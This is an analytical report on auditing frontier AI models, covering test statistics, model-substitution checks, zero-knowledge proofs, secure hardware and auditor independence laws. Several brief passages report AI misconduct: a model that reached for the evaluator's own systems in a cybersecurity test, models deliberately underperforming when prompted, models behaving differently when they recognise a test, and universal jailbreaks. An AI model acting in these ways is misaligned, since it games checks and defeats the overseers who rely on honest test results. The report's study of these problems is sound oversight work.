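Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p and, if the trials are independent, passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

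(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n.

With 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. At ten million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The actual rate may be much lower, or even zero, since a model that never fails would get the same clean result.

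If a known kind of fault occurs at rate p, the chance that at least one of n trials catches it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, 1,000 trials have a 9.5% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that fault would occur about 1,000 times a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at ten million uses | Chance of finding a one-in-10,000 fault |
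|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 95% |

Results with a few failures are just as uncertain. In the earlier example, a model refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests under a rule that allowed five failures. A model that complied with 6% of such requests would be over the limit, but it would still refuse at least 98 of 100 about one time in 18.

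Developers can learn more from the same number of tests by recording near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question was to produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of noting only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, which let them forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. A forecast based on 1,000 tests would therefore cover up to a million uses, or about two and a half hours of traffic for a system used ten million times a day.

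### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat the trials as independent, which they often aren't. An auditor who writes 50 questions and words each one 20 ways has 1,000 prompts. But if the wording never changes whether the model fails, the auditor has effectively run only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%.

The formulas also hold only if the auditor knows about every trial. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. A developer that ran the full set of trials 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one clean run to show the auditor. To interpret that run correctly, the auditor would need to know about the other 13.

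The most doubtful assumption is usually that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose a model fails only on long tasks with software tools, which make up 1% of its use, and it fails on 5% of those. At ten million uses a day, it would fail 5,000 times a day. An auditor who tested only short conversations would never see a failure, even after a billion trials. Drawing the test cases from logs of real use helps, but a model that nobody has used yet has no such logs.

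Random tests can understate the risk from attackers, who don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past a safeguard, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for it and share it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system the institute had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. For assessing deliberate misuse, the time skilled testers took to find a bypass is more useful than the model's failure rate on a fixed list of requests.

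### The elicitation gap

The institute's testers took minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in a later one. This is progress, but an auditor who gave up after an hour could have reported that the newer model had no such weakness.

Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem. A more skilled, patient or better-equipped user could get a model to do more than testers did, and this difference is called the elicitation gap. A failed test therefore proves only that this attempt didn't work, whereas a success proves that the model can do the task.

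The number of attempts allowed also makes a big difference to the result. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 20% of attempts. An auditor who allows one attempt per problem will report a score of 20%, but a user who can try ten times and recognise a correct answer will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This is the same formula as for detection, but here the repeated attempts help the attacker.

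Test results can also understate what a model can do. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that some models could deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, but that as of December 2025 the AI Security Institute had no evidence of models doing this spontaneously.

An auditor can narrow the gap with deeper access, more time and better tools, but can't know how much remains. The audit report should therefore state how many attempts the testers made, how long they spent and what tools they had. A developer can also leave a margin by adding safeguards when a model's score gets close to the danger threshold.

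### Tests that measure the wrong thing

An auditor can run a test correctly and still learn little about the risk it is supposed to measure. Birch, the fictional developer with the easy rules, gave its models a multiple-choice biology quiz. The quiz measures factual recall, but the risk is that someone will use the model to help make a weapon, which also takes materials, laboratory skill and a lot of troubleshooting. A model with a high score might be no more useful than a textbook, and one with a mediocre score might be very good at working out why an experiment failed.

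A model can also get a high score by cheating. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because the institute had set it up wrongly. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which triggered a security alert. A high score obtained that way would have been a poor measure of the model's skill at the task, although the attempt was arguably more worrying than a high score.

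The institute treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because the monitor may miss some. Graders that look for harmful answers can also miss some, which raises the bound on the failure rate p. If a grader misses half of all failures, it records them at a rate of p/2. A clean result then means that p/2 is below about 3/n, so the bound on p doubles to 6/n. For 1,000 trials, that is 0.6%, or 60,000 failures a day. The auditor can estimate what share of failures a grader misses by giving it answers that people have already identified as failures.

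A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, November 2026) reported that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. These tests made the models look less safe than they were, but a different model might look safer in tests than it is. Running more trials wouldn't help, because they would all have the same bias.

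At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that auditors make restricted claims instead. For example, an auditor might conclude that a model behaved safely under the test conditions and make no claim about how it behaves elsewhere.

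### Passing with one model and running another

Even a perfect test helps the public only if the public gets the model the auditor tested. A company could submit one model for the audit and then serve another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller models, compressed versions, versions with extra training and entirely different models as possible substitutions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds subtler changes, such as a cheaper hidden prompt or less time for the model to reason. Most of these changes save the company money.

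Even if the company is honest, any change after the test can cause the same mismatch, as Alder's late retraining did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with replies on their way to the user.

An auditor could check whether a public service runs the audited model by sending it prompts and comparing its replies with that model's. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains why this is hard. A dishonest provider might send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so most replies would be genuine. An honest provider's replies might differ from the auditor's because it runs the same model in a slightly different way. A comparison sensitive enough to detect the occasional substitution could therefore also lead to an honest provider being accused.

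An auditor who has the weights can check more reliably which model a provider is running. *TOPLOC* describes a method in which the provider supplies a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, and a checker compares it with the activity of the model the provider claims to be using. In the paper's tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. But Song points out that customers can't do this check if the company keeps its weights secret.

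### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography offers a way to do the check without access to the weights. The company first computes a short string, called a commitment, from the model's weights and publishes it. Changing even one weight produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly find another set of weights whose string matches the published one.

A commitment alone could have exposed Alder's skipped test. If Alder had recorded one with every test and every launch, the string for the biological weapons test wouldn't have matched the string for the launch. An auditor could spot this in seconds, but would still need reason to believe Alder had recorded the right strings.

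However, a company could publish a commitment to the audited model and answer its customers with another. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it, can connect the commitment to an actual reply:

1. The company commits to its weights, and the auditor confirms that the commitment matches the model they tested.
2. A user sends a prompt and receives a reply.
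3. The company expresses the calculation behind the reply as a huge set of equations. It then computes a proof that the committed weights, this prompt and this reply satisfy them.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof, and learns nothing about the weights.

The checker doesn't repeat the calculation, which may seem odd after all the trouble that random checks had with rare faults. Proof systems avoid that trouble by making errors common. They encode the data so that even a single wrong number changes a large share of the encoded values. In the code that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses, two different sets of data give encodings that differ in at least half of their positions. Someone who compared 30 random positions would miss the difference less than once in a billion times. (A real proof also has to show that the company did the encoding properly.)

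### What the proofs cost

Until recently these proofs were much too slow for large models. According to *DiFR* (2025), one system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. Another needed 803 seconds for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic and its academic collaborators released FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) reports its measured costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg's Sable handles smaller models but longer texts.

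| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Largest model proved** | 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | 32 billion parameters |
| **Longest text proved** | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| **Speed on one GPU** | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| **Cost relative to running the model** | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| **Size of a proof** | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
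| **Time to check on one processor thread or core** | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| **Keeps the weights secret** | Yes | No |

The relative overheads aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different chips and measured their proofs against different software for running the model. The proofs also cover different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choices and the point at which the model stopped. But each proof leaks a little information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so for now Sable suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

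A company handling ten million requests a day, each 1,024 tokens long, would need roughly 1,100 chips to run FlashProve on all of them. An auditor could instead pick 1,000 replies at random after the company had sent them and ask for proofs of only those, which one chip could produce in under three hours. If 1% of all replies came from another model, and none of those replies could pass verification, the auditor would miss the substitution in about one in 23,000 audits.

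Checking a single token per reply would be far less reliable. If the substitute model produced the same token as the audited model 90% of the time, only 0.1% of the sampled proofs would expose the substitution, and the auditor would miss it 37% of the time.

Companies also usually run their models with floating-point numbers, which can round slightly differently from one run to the next, while FlashProve and Sable prove a version that uses only integers. Song objects that the two versions can give different replies, in which case even an honest company can't produce a proof. The company could serve the integer version to everyone, but that changes the product. Sable's version of one 32-billion-parameter model had the same most likely next token as the original only 86% of the time, but its versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general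 knowledge and mathematics. The auditor would have to test the integer version, since that is the one the proofs cover.

Song's own design works with the floating-point version by checking random samples of the calculation. The chance of catching a cheat follows the auditor's detection formula, 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, where σ is the share of bad computation and k is the number of samples. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computing. The design is also at an early stage, and Song measured 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

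An approach that needs less computation is to check a random path through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes proofs that take milliseconds to produce and about 12 milliseconds to check. But they include the weights along the path, so a company that keeps its model secret might not want to hand out many proofs.

Proofs about how a company trained its model are less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and took about 131 seconds to generate the proof for a 512-token check, while companies train large models on trillions of tokens.

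### Secure hardware

A chip with a secure enclave can identify the software loaded there and sign a statement about it with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can compare that statement with the model they tested. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a 1–3% loss of speed on Nvidia's B200 chips with the right configuration, and 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, Confidential.ai, but the gap between a few percent more computation and 40 times as much is too large for their employer to matter much.

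The auditor then has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and to assume that nobody can get around the chip's defences. Older chips have known gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that Nvidia's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other H100s. The unencrypted links matter because large models usually run on several chips at once. Nvidia's next generation of chips encrypts both the memory and the links.

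For an audit in the next year or two, secure hardware seems the more practical way to cover all of a company's public traffic, and cryptographic proofs for a random sample of replies could serve as a check on the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* likewise describes proving which model version is running as technically feasible with current methods. Such proof would also benefit developers by helping them detect tampering by an employee or intruder.

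Neither method shows that the audited model is safe. Both cover only the systems the company applies them to, which may not include its unreleased models.

### Which claims an audit can settle

| Claim | What an audit can do | Evidence needed, or the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model's safeguards can fail | Establish it | One failure that the auditor can reproduce |
| The model can do a particular dangerous task | Establish it | One success without cheating |
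| The developer tested the exact version it released | Establish it | Matching commitments, and test records the auditor has confirmed |
| A particular reply came from the audited model | Establish it | A cryptographic proof of the whole reply, for models within current size limits |
| The model fails in less than 0.3% of ordinary uses | Support it | 1,000 clean, independent trials that resemble real use, and a reliable grader |
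| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Support it | Failed attempts by skilled testers with plenty of time and access |
| The public gets the audited model | Support it | Proofs for randomly chosen replies, or secure hardware from a maker the auditor trusts |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the tests | Support it | A comparison with records of real use |
| The model will fail less than once a day in ten million uses | Beyond a practical audit | About 30 million clean trials |
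| Nobody will find a way around the safeguards | Beyond any audit | Attackers can try methods that no tester thought of |
| The company runs no undisclosed models | Beyond current audits | A reliable account of all the company's computing power |

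## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with good access and sound tests may still write a lenient report, because the company under audit is usually also the customer. The company can replace an auditor it finds too strict. It can also ask several firms how they would interpret a phrase like "material deviation" before hiring one.

An auditor can have a large incentive to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $200,000 on each annual audit, and each year there is a 90% chance that the client renews the contract. On average, the auditor can expect nine more audits, worth $1.8 million in profit. If a critical report would cut the chance of renewal next year to 50%, the expected number falls to five. The auditor's expected profit from future audits therefore falls by $800,000, four times the profit on the current audit.

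Auditors also have a reputational reason to be strict, since a report from a notoriously soft auditor persuades nobody. This incentive is strongest when a company buys an audit to win over sceptics. When the law requires an audit, some companies will only want a report that satisfies the law, and a soft auditor suits them. Still, auditors sometimes criticise the clients who pay them, as they did in Europe's audits of large platforms.

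### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much payment and selection matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to commission an annual audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

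On paper, the scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the measurements.

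The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that qualified for this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. The treatment had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
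- **Repeat checks.** Technical staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

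Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported about 84% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found only 56% within it when they repeated the measurements. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

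In the treatment group, the gap between the auditors' results and the repeat checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5, so false reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%. Some auditors evidently still misreported results, because 39% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

Firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. These firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed, although some psychologists have argued that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

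Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

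Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and gave the others very little reason to do so.

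Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this pay had its own effect, but they didn't randomise it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if payment were central but auditors weren't assigned, and auditors could simply keep the extra money if their pay rose without repeat checks.

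A tentative estimate put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the repeat checks might have started to collude with the auditors.

### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that did similar work at hundreds of similar plants. There are only about five frontier AI developers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. With only two or three qualified firms to draw from, random selection would add little randomness, and it might select a firm that lacks the right expertise or also works for a competitor.

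AI audits are also harder to check by repeating them. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure again with the same kind of instrument. A second AI auditor can similarly recheck dated records, and anyone who counts the tests that Alder, the fictional developer, ran last year should get 23 out of 24. But two competent auditors might disagree in good faith about whether the missing test was a material deviation. A bonus for accuracy needs a correct answer to compare the audit with, and if the bonus instead depended on agreeing with the second auditor, it would reward the first for guessing what the second will write.

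Unreliable checks also deter less. In the earlier example, a lenient report was worth $800,000 to the auditor. If there is a 20% chance of a repeat check, and the check always exposes leniency, a lenient report is unprofitable only if getting caught would cost the auditor more than $4 million (800,000/0.2). If the check exposes leniency only half the time, that figure doubles to $8 million. A large accounting firm has that much to lose, but a specialist firm with twenty employees may not.

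AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Most work by invitation, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models. Even an evaluator funded entirely by charitable grants faces this pressure. Paying auditors from a neutral fund would not remove it unless they also had a right to access future models.

The experiment's finding about the old system may apply best to AI audits. When plants chose their own auditors and nobody checked the results, false reporting was widespread, even though auditors were certified, faced a limit on consecutive audits and could lose their certificates.

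### Enron and the credit rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid debts and overstated profits. Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so losing Enron as a client could have cost Andersen about twice the audit fee. Enron had disclosed these payments to its shareholders months before the collapse, which suggests that disclosing such payments is a weak protection by itself.

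Nobody can be sure that the consulting income influenced the auditor, since the $25 million audit fee was already a reason to keep the client. But it is a good reason to be suspicious of auditors who also sell advice, and in 2002 the US Congress restricted the services they could offer to the companies they audit.

Credit rating agencies show that the ordinary fee alone can cause trouble. They grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and the debt's issuer usually pays for the grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value.

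Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the problem, both from 2011. Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors in slices. The agency's surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side, and differences between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

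In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers would have to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to pay only if it liked the rating, but issuers still chose the agency.

A few big agencies dominated the market. Duflo and colleagues accept that, in general, a famous firm should have more to lose from bad work than an obscure one, but they think recent American history shows that a concentrated market can't keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. AI auditing is likely to be concentrated too, at least for the next few years.

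### Taking the choice or the payment away from the developer

The most direct remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. A regulator could draw one at random from an approved list, as in Gujarat, or pick the firm with the most suitable expertise. The developer would need a right to object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, but the regulator would have to prevent it from using that right to reject strict auditors. If officials can pick freely, a government could also send friendly auditors to companies it likes and hostile ones to companies it doesn't.

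Auditors assigned to the same developer for several years would spend less effort learning how it works, which Duflo and colleagues recognise as a reason for longer assignments in complex fields. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the possibility that, with so few developers, government assessment would be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry.

Developers could also pay into a common fund, which would then pay the auditors. If five developers were each audited once a year at $1 million per audit, they would need to contribute $5 million a year between them. Setting the fee and the scope of the audits is harder than raising the money. If the fund pays too little, auditors will skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat, and if it pays generously without checking quality, developers will overpay for poor audits. The fund also does little if developers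 still choose which auditors it pays.

Brundage and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that assess AI, list insurers and business customers as other possible payers. An insurer has a financial reason to estimate risk accurately, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has little reason to pay an auditor to distinguish the two risks. Business customers care mostly about faults that would affect their own operations.

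Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these alternatives because the evidence on them is so limited. In January they called for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026. In Illinois and under the White House accord, the developer still hires the auditor.

### Rotation, cooling-off periods and limits on other ties

If developers go on choosing and paying, the law can still limit how close they get to their auditors.

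**Mandatory rotation** makes a company change auditors after a few years. The auditor has less future income to protect and knows that a successor will soon review the same records. But each new auditor has to learn the company's systems, and each change gives another firm access to its secrets. With three qualified firms and a three-year limit, a developer would be back with its first auditor six years after leaving it. A firm that expects to lose this client may also want a reputation for leniency to attract the next one.

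After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress instead required audit firms to change the lead partner on each client's audit every five years, which costs less but lets the firm keep its income from the client.

A fixed, non-renewable term might work better than rotation alone. If the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor for a critical report or extend the contract after a favorable one, the $800,000 incentive in the earlier example would disappear. But a developer could be stuck with an incompetent auditor for years unless a regulator could remove it.

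**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The wait stops engineers from auditing systems they recently built, and makes it harder for auditors to use an audit to win a job at the company. Excluding recent employees is a serious drawback in AI because they are often the people who best understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting them work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work.

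Shares cause a similar problem because many frontier AI experts own stock in the companies auditors would examine, and former employees of private companies can find it hard to sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the developer and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

**Disclosure of ties** is the cheapest measure, since an auditor can publish its fees, its other contracts with the developer and its employees' previous jobs at almost no cost. Readers can then give less weight to a report from an auditor that would lose a lot of business by displeasing the developer. Disclosure may not be enough, however, as Enron's shareholders had much of this information about its auditor and still lost their money.

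**A ban on selling advice** to audited developers stops an auditor from assessing controls it helped design and from using a cheap audit to win consulting work. It could also keep good firms out of auditing, because they would have to choose between the two for each developer and consulting may pay better. With so few experts available, the loss of each firm would be noticeable.

Some regulators and professional bodies also worry when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A specialist that audited all five frontier developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get 20% of its fees from each. A strict limit would therefore favour large accounting firms, whose other clients would keep each developer's share small, over the specialists who know most about AI.

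### How the Illinois act compares

The Illinois General Assembly adopted few of these measures:

| Measure | Illinois act |
|---|---|
| **Someone other than the developer chooses the auditor** | No |
| **Payment from a common fund** | No |
| **Fee independent of the findings** | Yes |
| **No financial interest between auditor and developer** | Yes, but the act doesn't define "financial interest" |
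| **Disclosure of ties** | Partly: the report lists staff members' conflicts of interest, but needn't state the auditor's fees |
| **Mandatory rotation** | No |
| **Cooling-off period** | No |
| **Ban on selling advice** | Not expressly |

The rule on fees prevents the crudest abuse, a bonus for a clean report. But like the 2008 agreement on credit ratings, it lets the customer hire someone else next time. A developer that changes auditors doesn't have to explain why, so readers may have to guess whether it replaced the old one for being incompetent or for being too strict.

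The strength of the ban on financial interests depends on what "financial interest" means. Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing Alder and $3 million from advising it on safety. In accounting, a financial interest usually means something like shares or a loan, and by that definition the arrangement would be legal. A court could read the phrase more broadly and count the consulting contract. But an audit contract also gives the auditor a stake in keeping the client, and the act clearly allows audit contracts. It lets the developer pay the auditor "for its services", without specifying that these must be audit services.

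The ban also applies to the auditor and the developer, but for individual staff, the act requires the report to list their conflicts. An employee of the audit firm who owned shares in Alder might therefore be able to work on the audit, as long as the report disclosed the shares.

Illinois already has a way to collect money for a common fund. Each large developer must pay a proportional share of what it costs the state to administer the act. This levy doesn't currently pay for audits. The state could raise it and use the money to hire the auditors, but that would take new legislation.

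### Undefined independence in the White House accord

The voluntary White House accord appears to require even less. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised it for promising independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

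Avani Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. Schellman, the company in the title, sells accredited AI assurance, so strict rules on qualifications could bring it customers and exclude some of its competitors. This is reason for caution about the remedy, particularly if it involves a credential Schellman already has. The criticism may still be right, and anyone can check it against the accord's single page of text.

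Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. In another example, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. A developer can get such a report even from a strict auditor, because the auditor will miss problems outside the agreed scope.

The deadlines the companies accepted in December may have made the auditor's role less clear. The Jerusalem Post quotes their promise to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This could mean that the auditor will help with the monitoring, but in Stan's reading only the internal team will do it. If the auditor does help, it will later have to assess controls it helped to operate.

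The six companies could resolve some of this without waiting for a law. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, and the companies could make that a condition of the contract.

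## Bodies that license auditors or test models themselves

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an auditor, but the auditor won't need a licence. In September 2026, California passed two laws that set rules for AI auditors without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. In both states, people who read an audit report need a reason to trust the auditor. A government can provide one by licensing private verifiers or by authorising certifiers to approve products before sale. It can also test models itself.

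| | Licensed verifier (proposed US FRONTIER Act) | Product certifier (EU notified body) | Public tester (US, UK and EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | The developer's safety framework, records, staff and systems | Technical documents and the provider's quality system | The model, often before release |
| **Who decides** | A private firm with a government licence | A body that a member state has authorised | Government staff |
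| **What comes out** | A report on whether the developer controls its risks well enough | A certificate that the provider needs before it can sell the product | Test results, which may stay private |

### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensed verifiers owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They think governments can decide which outcomes are acceptable but are too slow, and know too little, to write good technical rules for AI. In their scheme, the government sets the outcome, for instance a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve it. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails.

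Companies that can choose their regulator could look for the most lenient one. The threat of losing its licence should deter a regulator from being lenient if the government can measure outcomes, and self-driving cars have enough accidents to expose a bad regulator fairly quickly. Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a good regulator's clients would cause one every 1,000 years on average, and a bad regulator's clients one every 100 years. After ten years, the bad regulator would still have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of a clean record. Officials would have to judge its methods, but the case for licensing regulators assumes that officials lack the expertise to do that.

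Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, favours competing verifiers because they can improve their methods, while a statute that fixes one testing method soon goes out of date. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom member calls such a verifier an independent verification organization (IVO) and says the approach dates back a decade.

### SB 813 and the protection it lost

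The first AI version of SB 813 offered developers who used a private certifier an affirmative defence if a certified model injured someone. The developer could have avoided liability even if the injured person proved their case. An amendment reduced this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person overcame that assumption with evidence. A later rewrite dropped the presumption. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the successive drafts.

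Under the enacted law, an audit that follows one of the state's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A jury can consider the audit and still find that the developer was careless.

The presumption would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily. If a developer expected to pay $10 million a year in claims and a certificate would halve that, the certificate would be worth $5 million a year. But it would be worth just as much if the certifier had done almost no work, so developers would have had a strong reason to choose a lenient one. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to look for lenient certifiers, but also less reason to use IVOs at all.

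California's *SB 813*, as enacted (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. A company may pay an IVO market rates to assess it, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO and expressly does not require developers to hire one.

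### AB 1405 and the registration of auditors

California's other law, AB 1405, is stricter on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

In 2025 the bill covered only audits required by state statute, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. That would have left out frontier developers, since California doesn't require them to be audited. The final wording seems to include a voluntary audit of whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish.

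Registration is much easier to get than a licence. An auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and its standard procedures, and the state issues a number. The law requires no exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules that apply after registration are more demanding:

- An auditor can't assess a control or system that it materially helped to design, build or operate. This would rule out the arrangement that Avani Desai criticised in the White House accord, in which a firm assesses its own advice.
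- People who worked for the developer on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors can't seek a job with the developer during the audit, although an earlier draft would also have made them wait a year afterwards.
- The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor couldn't assess. A rule like this in Europe would have made it easier to compare the audits of YouTube and TikTok.

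Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting instead of those in AB 1405. The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

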